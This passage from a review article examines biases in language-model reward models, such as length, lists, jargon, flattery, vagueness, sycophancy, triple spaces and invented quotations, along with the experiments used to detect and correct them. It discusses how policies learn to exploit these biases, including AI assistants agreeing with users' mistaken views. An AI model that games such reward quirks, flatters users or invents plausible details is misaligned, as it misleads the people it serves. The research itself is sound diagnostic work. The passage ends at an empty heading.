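The test also uses only one rewrite per comparison, so the edited response has GPT-4o-mini's polish and the other response doesn't. If the reward model gives higher scores to polished text, lengthened versions of B win too often and shortened versions of A lose too rarely. The first error adds flips and the second removes them, but they may not cancel out. A preference between two nearly equal scores may also flip after any rewrite. Rewriting A at its original length would show how often that happens, and without this baseline the 47.4% can't be treated as the share due to length.

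Kim and colleagues filtered their edits with a classifier that predicts whether two responses mean the same thing. But they trained it on the edits themselves, labelling every content-fixed edit as equivalent and every length-fixed edit as different. If GPT-4o-mini habitually dropped useful details when shortening, the classifier would have learned to treat responses with and without those details as equivalent. It rejected less than 1% of the content-fixed edits.

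They then trained new reward models on both kinds of pair. In the content-fixed pairs, the shortened A loses to B, and in the length-fixed pairs, A beats a version of itself with worse content. They tested the models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a response at least two length groups shorter than the other. An existing reward model matched the voters' choice on only 24.9% of these pairs. After training on the edited pairs, it matched on 49.3%, and a second model, trained from OpenLLaMA-3B, matched on 50.8%.

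The 24.9% is strong evidence from sampled text. Longer answers may usually win because they are better, but people had judged the shorter answer better in these pairs, so confounding by quality should favour the shorter one. The reward model still chose the longer answer about three times in four. It may have been responding to details or formatting that come with length, but these did not lead the voters to prefer the longer answer.

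The improvement after training is less impressive, since guessing would score 50%. The training removed a preference for long answers, but the results don't show that the models learned to recognise better short ones. It is also hard to say that the method preserves general quality, because the original model averaged only 48.6% on RewardBench, where guessing also gets about half of the pairs right. The retrained models averaged 48.6% and 50.6%.

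### Newer models that penalise verbosity

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the state of the art, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. For each problem, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then made the correct solution more verbose, raising the average to 477 words. A reward model unaffected by verbosity should score the verbose correct solution above the incorrect one as often as it does the concise correct solution.

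All five models failed this test by a statistically significant margin, but in different directions. The oldest, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance with solutions of normal length and much better when the correct one was verbose. Several of the newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer instead. Fein and colleagues point out that developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and conclude that such curation can introduce the opposite bias.

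These are single rewrites, but polish is unlikely to explain the penalty, because it should raise the verbose version's score. A mistake introduced during rewriting could lower the score, and so could a reasonable penalty for bloat, although bloat hardly justifies scoring a wrong answer higher. Polish could also explain why the DeBERTa model scores verbose versions higher, so its reward for verbosity is less certain than the newer models' penalty.

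### Is length bias an artefact?

Reber and colleagues' objection applies to some of the early evidence. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), for instance, plots the scores of 4,000 sampled responses against their lengths and treats the strong correlation as a sign that the reward model contradicts human intent. But a reward model that responded only to useful content could produce the same correlation. The objection also applies to the correlations that Singhal and colleagues found.

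The claim that length bias is mainly an artefact is still too broad. Singhal and colleagues removed part of the correlation with no loss of accuracy, so useful content probably doesn't explain all of it. Kim and colleagues' existing reward model chose long answers even where people preferred short ones. These were small models trained on older data, whereas Reber and colleagues chose some of the best open reward models available in 2024. By 2026, Fein and colleagues were finding penalties for verbosity. Reward models seem to have changed, partly because developers reacted to the early findings, so results for one generation are weak evidence about another.

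A large naive difference and a small RATE estimate can both be correct for the same reward model, as were the differences of 0.7 for sampled answers and 0.2 for padded ones in the first section's invented example. A developer who wants to know whether padding raises the reward should use the figure from edited answers. It is fair to call the figure from sampled answers an artefact only if someone has presented it as the effect of length alone.

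RATE can also understate an effect that matters in practice. Suppose a reward model scores answers higher for every extra detail, relevant or not. A policy trained on it will learn to write long answers full of tangents. If GPT-4o lengthens answers with empty phrases, as it did with the answer about stretching, the double-rewrite estimate will miss the effect. Researchers can address this by requesting separate sets of rewrites that add filler, tangential facts and relevant facts. Kim and colleagues' separate edits partly do this, and rewriting the answers twice would control for the polish that rewriting adds.

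### From scores to trained policies

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate describes only the reward model, and that it is unclear how the estimate translates into the behaviour of a policy trained on that reward. As the invented example showed, training can lengthen answers even when length itself has no effect on the score.

Kim and colleagues' training runs show the opposite mismatch. They trained a policy against the existing reward model, which had favoured the longer answer in three quarters of the Arena pairs, and its answers became less than 1% shorter than before. Policies trained against the two corrected reward models wrote answers a little over half as long. These policies also won 31 to 33% of comparisons with a stronger model, against 28% for the first policy. After adjustment for length, they won 36 to 37%, against 19%. The corrected reward models had also learned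 from the length-fixed pairs, so the shorter answers and extra wins can't be credited to the removal of length bias alone.

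## Five stylistic habits judged by reward models and by people

An edited pair can show that a reward model scores an answer higher for being longer, but not whether a good judge would do the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had people judge the same edited pairs as the models. They studied five features common in language models' writing: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

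They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they mostly used researchers' questions about language processing, which call for specific answers. GPT-4o answered each question, then used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting to make the edited pair, first strengthening the feature and then weakening it.

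Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged them. Three people also judged each pair and could call a tie. These people were crowdworkers for all but the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged because they often required expert knowledge.

### Skew and miscalibration

For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be the same for the majority of the human judges. Over N pairs,

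skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | mᵢ − hᵢ |.

Suppose a model prefers the longer version in six of ten pairs, a skew of 60%, and people prefer it in three, a skew of 30%. If those three pairs are among the model's six, the model and people disagree on three pairs, and the model's miscalibration is 30%. If the three pairs are among the other four, they disagree on nine, and its miscalibration is 90%.

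The table gives the reward models' results. The figure for length follows from the average miscalibration over all five features (39.4%).

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Flattery | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
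| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

The general-purpose judges differed from the reward models mainly on flattery. They chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time.

### When a preference is not a fault

The reward models responded most strongly to structure, but they also disagreed with people least about it. An investigator with only the models' scores would have ranked structure as the worst fault. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) judged bias from models' preferences alone in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed one formatting pattern at a time from natural responses, made 200 pairs per pattern, and counted a model as unbiased if it preferred each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with a list in about 76% of pairs. Without human judgements of those pairs, we can't tell whether this is a bias or a reasonable preference for lists because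 they are easier to read.

Jargon is the opposite case. The reward models chose it in 47.5% of pairs, a skew that looks almost neutral, but people chose it in only 20.9%. A model that picked the jargon at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people on 48.5% of them. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half, so their choices did not help predict where people would accept technical language.

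*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings of 29,347 responses by 1,396 people, who had first answered a survey about how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Among responses to the same prompt, features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. A reward model that matches people's choices may therefore share habits that those people would not endorse.

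The human majorities were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting at random would average 75%. The rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so the majority on a single pair is weak evidence of what people prefer, and even an excellent model would often disagree with it. The averages are more reliable. People preferred the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs that produced a majority, which is unlikely to be chance. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those judges knew what the study was testing.

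### What else the edits changed

For length, GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer and change nothing else. In the printed example, the short answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. It also calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". A reward model that prefers this version may be responding to the extra facts or the jargon. Rewriting twice does not reliably correct for added facts.

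The printed example for vagueness has a similar flaw. The question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer discusses particular kinds of model in prose, while the vague one goes through a series of labelled topics, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", and so looks more structured. People chose the specific answer and the reward model chose the vague one. Since reward models prefer structured versions nine times in ten, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

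Human judgements of the same pairs partly compensate for impure edits. People also read the extra facts and the labelled topics, so when they disagree with the model, the disagreement is real whatever the edit changed, though it doesn't show which feature caused it.

The second rewrite for structure was supposed to remove the structure, but the instruction to GPT-4o printed in the appendix is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, because otherwise both versions would be structured and people would have had little reason to prefer the first so often.

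### Whether the training data explain the habits

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, which was used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these as human annotators' choices and suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances in such data into exaggerated preferences.

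Most of the labels came from other models, however. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and people labelled only 13,930 (17%). The 65.5% therefore mostly describes which answers ArmoRM scored higher. When Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on their edited pairs, it scored the version with a list higher only 50.5% of the time. If lists had equally little effect on its scores for the Skywork pairs, the structured answers scored higher because of something else that tended to come with structure. A new reward model trained on those labels could still learn to reward the structure itself.

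Zhang and colleagues also found that a small amount of data can create a preference for lists. They trained a reward model on preference pairs after removing every example with a list, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs whose answers differed only in whether they used a list, with the list always preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model preferred lists 77.5% of the time. Natural pairs give a weaker signal because their answers differ in many ways, but an imbalance of 65.5% across a whole collection could plausibly produce a strong preference for structure.

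The explanation works less well for the other features. The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, although the training labels slightly favoured it. For vagueness, the training labels were about as unfavourable as people's judgements of the edited pairs, so the models' preference for vague answers probably did not come from the labels. The structured look of those answers could explain it.

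Bharadwaj and colleagues also report three kinds of correlation between how much two answers differ in a feature and which answer wins. Two use the edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation is −0.12 with human judgements and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The texts are the same, so the difference must come from the judges. The third kind uses the natural training pairs, which have different texts and different judges, and it is positive for structure and jargon. The −0.12 is therefore not evidence that the training labels discouraged these features. It also averages opposing preferences, since people strongly favoured structure and disliked jargon.

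### Sycophancy in natural preferences and edited prompts

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had earlier used natural pairs to ask whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted

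P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σⱼ αⱼ φⱼ ),

where φⱼ is 1 if response A has more of feature j, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. If two responses differ only in feature j, the one with more of it wins with probability σ(αⱼ). No single feature moved this probability more than about 6 points from 50%. Agreement with the user was among the most predictive features, and truthfulness helped too.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Accurate prediction does not rule out confounding, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with one measured feature hidden at a time, to simulate an unmeasured confounder. Agreement still ranked near the top of the features. This is reassuring about confounders that resemble the measured features, but less so about others.

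The regression did not include whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess both the users' claims and the responses. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Much of this preference is for agreeing with users who are right. In hh-rlhf, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception, with a gap of 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' estimates, these gaps are not adjusted for other features of the responses.

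Sharma and colleagues also used edited pairs, but they edited the user's message. They asked five AI assistants to comment on an argument, with or without a sentence such as "I really like the argument". The assistants were more positive when the user liked the argument and more negative when the user disliked it. This edit is unusually clean because it adds one fixed sentence and leaves the argument unchanged. It shows that the user's opinion changes what the assistants write, but not that human preferences taught them this. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

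A third experiment compared prepared answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, though the false answer still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% was therefore due to the missing explanation rather than to the reward model favoring agreement. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

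These false answers differ from the flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Their rewrites made an answer more agreeable in tone, often on a matter of opinion, and the reward models favored this no more than people did. That result provides little evidence about whether the same models would favor a factual error.

### Training on edited pairs

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they also included some natural pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

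| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The models clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon. In every new pair, the losing answer has the feature, so the models learn to penalize it whether or not people dislike it. The penalty probably overcorrected for flattery and structure, which the models had not favored more than people did to begin with.

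The figures for length show the limits of a general penalty. If every changed verdict went from the longer version to the shorter one, 9.3 points of changes were towards the human majority and 5.9 were away from it (a total of 15.2 and a net gain of 3.4), so about 61% of the changes were right. People preferred the shorter version in 66% of all pairs, so the models seem to have moved towards short answers in general without learning which long answers were padded. The same calculation for vagueness gives 88% correct changes, because people nearly always disliked the vague version.

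GPT-4o made both the training edits and the test edits, with the same instructions for adding each feature. The models may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, which would make the training less useful for jargon from other writers. Labels can also be wrong, because lengthening a rejected answer may add useful facts, as in the exercise example, and make it better than the preferred answer. *RewardExplainer* uses the same method but keeps an edited pair only if the preferred answer is still better in substance.

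The method in *DynaCF* uses edits only for diagnosis. The reward model being trained scores each preferred answer with and without surface features such as headings or confident phrasing. The method then gives each natural pair the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the score gap between the two answers, plus a penalty if the edit reverses the preference. If removing the formatting shrinks a gap of 0.8 to 0.3, then s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much. With a small base model, accuracy on the hardest part of one benchmark, RM-Bench, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Also training on the edited pairs lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4. The drop is small, but it agrees with earlier findings on text classifiers that edits can be more useful for testing than for training.

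*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes Crome, a method that trains reward models on edited pairs, but the edits change an answer's quality instead of its style. A language model lists what matters for each question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. These edits can also alter the style, so Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally, since neither is useful there. The loss for these ties is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference in scores, and it is smallest when Δ is zero.

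Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. On examples where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, it rose from 63.5% to 83.2%, although Crome does not specifically correct for length. When Srivastava and colleagues instead built the edits around five stylistic features, including length and formatting, the results were clearly worse. But after training with Crome's preferences, a policy's answers were less than 4% shorter than after training with those of the ordinary reward model.

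## Searching for unknown biases in reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five stylistic features before editing any answers. An edit can only test a feature that somebody has thought of, and few people would think to check whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words. Researchers can discover features that nobody had in mind by sampling responses and looking for what the high-scoring ones have in common. Confounding may make these suggestions wrong, but edits can then test them.

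### Features drawn from natural preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) extracts features from preference data without choosing them in advance. It studies the human choices that reward models learn from, rather than the reward models themselves.

They begin with embeddings, long lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a text. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they subtract one embedding from the other. The result represents how the responses differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each difference by combining a few learned patterns, called features. It has 32 features to choose from and uses about four per pair, so each one tends to capture a recurring contrast, such as one response using emojis and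 the other not.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the contrast in words. To check the description, another model reads 300 other pairs and decides which response fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these decisions correlate with the feature's values, which happened for about 20 of the 32 features in an average dataset. Finally, they fit

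P(A preferred to B) = σ( α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ ),

where zⱼ is the value of feature j for the pair, positive if A has more of it, and ℓ is the difference in word count.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a response that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and one with headings, lists or bold text was 19 points more likely to win. In hh-rlhf, by contrast, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to in hh-rlhf.

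Several checks suggest that the features describe real contrasts. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The matching was therefore fairly lenient, but the gap is large. Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features, and the median rating was "interpretable" for all of them and "helpful" for 41. In predicting preferences, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did.

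Movva and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks shows that a feature causes the preference, but add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise irrelevance, or it might learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Adding a sentence about sustainability to answers to questions where it is relevant, and to questions where it is not, would show which it had learned.

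One experiment tests a cause by changing the labels instead of the texts. A reward model trained on the Arena votes got only 8.9% of the safety questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, in RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% right and did no worse on other subjects. So those votes caused much of the unsafe behaviour, though reversing them also changes the reward for everything else the winning responses had in common.

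The preferences this method can discover depend on how the responses were sampled. If both responses in every pair express secular values, the data cannot reveal a preference between secular and traditional ones, which is another case of the overlap problem. Annotators for two of the datasets received the same instructions, but the method found different kinds of feature in each. PRISM, which contains responses from 21 language models, mostly revealed preferences about tone and refusals. Community Alignment, in which one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, revealed more preferences about content.

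Sparse autoencoders can also be applied to a reward model's internal activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) uses them to find the features that most raise or lower the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Wang and colleagues tried something similar in their search for undesirable features but had less success, so they turned to written hypotheses.

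### A list of attributes and an accidental discovery

An earlier method combined samples with edits. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o pairs of responses with their scores and had it list attributes that might explain the difference. They grouped its suggestions and combined them with attributes from earlier work into a fixed list of 15, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. GPT-4o then edited the higher-scoring response to make it worse on one of these attributes, or the lower-scoring response to make it better. The researchers counted how often each kind of edit reversed the reward model's preference.

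The results passed a basic check. Of the three small reward models, the only one trained on data about harmlessness reversed its preferences most often when a good response became harmful. But GPT-4o's instructions were also to make the edited response better or worse than the other response overall, so a reversal could reflect general quality as much as the named attribute.

The most surprising finding concerned the phrase "the hell", which was not on the list. GPT-4o often inserted it when making a response less appropriate, and in one example two reward models scored the ruder version higher. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs to see whether this was typical. Of the five models, the worst, which had 1.4 billion parameters, preferred the ruder version in 75% of pairs, and the best preferred it in 15%. The two models from the original example preferred it in 56% and 30% of pairs,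 so the example was misleading for the second model.

### Proposing, editing and selecting

Wang and colleagues turned such discoveries into a systematic search. They looked for features that a reward model likes and a good judge dislikes. Without the judge, a search for high scores would mostly find genuine virtues. The search went as follows:

1. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as questions about made-up events, and had language models write user prompts for each.
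2. Six open language models answered the prompts. The reward model under study, Skywork-V2-8B, scored the answers. It ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.
3. Another language model read several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposed features that distinguished them. The researchers had reversed the scores, so that the answers with the highest reward looked like the worst ones. This encouraged the model to look for faults. They also didn't tell it that it was studying a reward model, to keep it from listing biases it already knew about.
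4. GPT-5-mini added each proposed feature to sampled answers, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scored both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which was better.
5. The search kept the candidates with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge. A language model wrote four variations of each, and these went back to the fourth step.
6. The survivors faced new prompts and three rewriters, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The researchers corrected for the number of candidates, then removed duplicates and any features that people would not mind.
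7. The remaining 17 candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, went through a final test on prompts that had played no part in the search. To pass, a candidate needed significant results from at least two of the three rewriters.

Ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The held-out prompts matter because a search that tests hundreds of features will find some that score well by luck. Requiring two rewriters to agree partly protects against the habits of any one of them, but not against habits they share, such as polishing the text.

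The judge's verdicts are also open to question. One candidate bias, for users who want support for a conspiracy theory, was suggesting a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. In a printed example, the rewriter added this suggestion to the bare reply "I can't help with that," which some people would call an improvement. Wang and colleagues argue that any capable judge would reach similar conclusions and print examples for readers to check, but they did not collect human ratings like those Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

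The repeated variation seems to help. With the total number of candidates fixed at 320, five rounds of selection found more and stronger biases than three, and three found more than a single round did. But each version ran only once, and only six topics produced results to compare.

### Triple spaces

The search found the preference for triple spaces on questions about politicians and political events. The table traces where this preference came from. The middle column is the average change in the reward model's score when a rewriter adds the feature, and the last column is how often the judge preferred the version with it.

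| Round | Feature | Change in score | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

One sampled response contained a typo, which prompted the first hypothesis, that the reward model rewards typos. But typos lowered the score, and so did doubled words. The search presumably kept both because the judge strongly disliked them, and finding features the judge disliked was one of its two goals. A later variation turned out to be rewarded, so the sampled responses supplied only a starting point.

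The edit is unusually clean because the words stay the same in the printed examples, so polish or added content can't explain the higher score. The reason for the preference is still unclear. Extra spaces can increase the number of tokens, so the reward model may prefer longer inputs rather than wide gaps. The preference also depends on the topic, appearing for most but not all conversational prompts that called for plain text. Similarly, the reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

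### Invented details

For questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that included a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. For example, a user asked whether a video game update had secretly allowed play between different consoles and computers. The original answer said only that this could not be verified. The rewriter added that the game's developer had stated "No crossplay changes."

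Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias toward specific invented details that are false but not obviously so, and wrote their own description of it before seeing the test results. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 (±0.51), but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. For a pair that differs by 2.52, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the version with invented details a 93% chance of being preferred. A difference of 0.41, as for triple spaces, gives a 60% chance.

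The edits do not show that the reward model favors falsehood itself, because it may reward specific details whether or not they are true and be unable to detect that an event never happened. Adding accurate details to answers about real events would test this possibility. Either way, a policy trained on questions about events that never happened would get a higher reward for inventing details. Wang and colleagues speculate that this kind of bias helps explain why reinforcement learning can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

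### Rare features in training and in the search

Whether a policy learns one of these habits depends on how often it already writes that way. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning from the first section, training multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two responses by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between their scores. Suppose a policy initially writes the triple-spaced version of an answer one millionth as often as the normal version. With a bonus of 0.41, the two become equally likely when

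β = ln(1,000,000) / 0.41 ≈ 34.

If a version with invented details starts out one hundredth as likely as the version without them and receives a bonus of 2.52, the corresponding value is only ln(100)/2.52, or about 1.8. Actual training is even less likely to produce triple spaces, because it can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. The bias toward triple spaces might therefore never matter in practice, while the bias toward invented details plausibly would.

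None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, but the responses came from only six models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and nobody planned to train any of them on this reward model. The published percentages also suggest about 250 responses per topic, and a sample of that size would miss a feature with a true rate of 1% about 8% of the time.

Rarity limits the search as well as the training. To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model by adding a bonus for responses that contained bulleted or numbered lists, section headers, or an opening such as "Sure". The language model that proposes features often found the planted one even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bonus. It did worst when nearly all or nearly none of the responses had the feature. Each estimate came from only ten attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

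One would expect this pattern from comparing samples. If a share p of responses have a feature, a group of eight includes responses both with and without it with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is one half and 8% when p is 1% or 99%. Weak training also has little effect on very rare or very common features, because its effect is proportional to p(1 − p). The biases that samples reveal most easily are therefore also the ones that a policy like the sampled models could learn fastest. The search needs invented variations to find the other biases, and its chance of finding them depends on which variations a language model proposes.

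### Testing explanations of single pairs

*RewardExplainer* compares the two kinds of evidence more directly, using a language model trained to explain a reward model's preferences. The explainer reads two responses, is told which scored higher, and names features that might be responsible, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation". A rewriter then adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it, by any amount.

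The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then had it propose several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, tested the explanations with edits, and trained it to favour those that passed. The final test used 300 new pairs, with three explanations each. The table gives the range across three reward models and, for the trained explainer, three versions of different sizes. "Matches the preference" is how often another language model, given only the explanation and the two responses, picked the response that had scored higher.

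| Source of explanations | Addition passes | Removal passes | Both pass | Matches the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o choosing from Jiang and colleagues' list | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o, free choice | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Explainer, imitation only | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| Explainer, trained on edit results | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% | 82–92% |

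The first row is not a fair test of Jiang and colleagues' method. They edited responses for all 15 attributes and used the changes in the reward model's scores to identify which attributes mattered. Here GPT-4o picked three attributes by reading the pair, without using the edits.

High numbers in the last column are easier to reach because the explainer already knew which response had scored higher. An explanation can match the preference by describing any real difference between the responses, even one that doesn't affect the reward model's score. If the higher-scoring response has bullet points and correct facts, "uses bullet points" will match even if only the facts raised the score. So up to 92% of the trained explainer's descriptions fit the preferred response, but fewer than half passed both edit tests.

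### False explanations or failed edits

Many of the explanations were probably false because of confounding, where a feature accompanies high scores without causing them. But false explanations alone can't easily produce such low pass rates. If a feature had no effect and each edit moved the score at random, about half the additions and half the removals would still pass. GPT-4o's explanations passed slightly less often than that in both directions. Polish from the rewriter can't explain the low rates either, since it would help additions pass but make removals fail.

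Many explanations may have failed because the rewriter could not make a proper edit. The procedure discards an explanation if the feature isn't clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response, and the rewriter may decline if no small edit would work. For one reward model, the trained explainers' pass rates correspond exactly to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of explanations they wrote, so explanations without a usable edit seem to have counted as failures. The reported ratings of rewrite quality are high, but they can't cover edits the rewriter never made.

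The instructions also make some true explanations hard to confirm, because the rewriter must not correct mistakes or add facts, reasoning or examples. If a response scored higher because it was correct, a rewriter that follows the instructions cannot make the other response correct, though it can change the style much more easily. Training the explainer on the results would then teach it to prefer explanations that are easy to edit for, as well as true ones, and either preference could produce the improvement in the table.

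Passing both tests isn't conclusive evidence for an explanation, either. In one printed example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring response said, confusingly, that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. The proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context. To add this feature, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose by 2.7 points. But the edit also added a clear denial that the response had lacked. In the higher-scoring response, the rewriter moved the denial from the beginning to after the account of why cattle can't fly, and the score fell by 1.3. The second edit is better evidence for the effect of directness, because both versions contain the denial.

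To decide between the two readings, it would help to know how many of the failed explanations had no usable edit and how many had an edit that left the score unchanged or moved it the wrong way. Testing explanations on response pairs they weren't written for would show how many pass by luck. Averaging over many prompts, as Wang and colleagues do, is more reliable than checking the direction of a single change, although it can't show why one response beat another.

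The researchers also used the explainer to look for biases. They took pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, kept the explanations that had passed both tests, and had GPT-5.5 group them. For one reward model, this produced six habits, including padding, formal language and repeating the user's own details. People's disagreement with the reward model about a pair doesn't show that they dislike the particular feature, so it is still a hypothesis that these habits are undesirable.

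To correct the biases, they added the habits to rejected answers and trained the reward models on the results, mixed with ordinary preference data. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points for the three models. Training on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it by 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points, so about 60% or more of each gain did not require knowing the biases.

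## A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Researchers judged most of the corrections described so far by rescoring fixed sets of responses. A developer also needs to know how a policy will behave after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with a simple correction for length bias, a fixed deduction for every token. The trained policy gave shorter answers but got more facts wrong.

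### What the penalty changed

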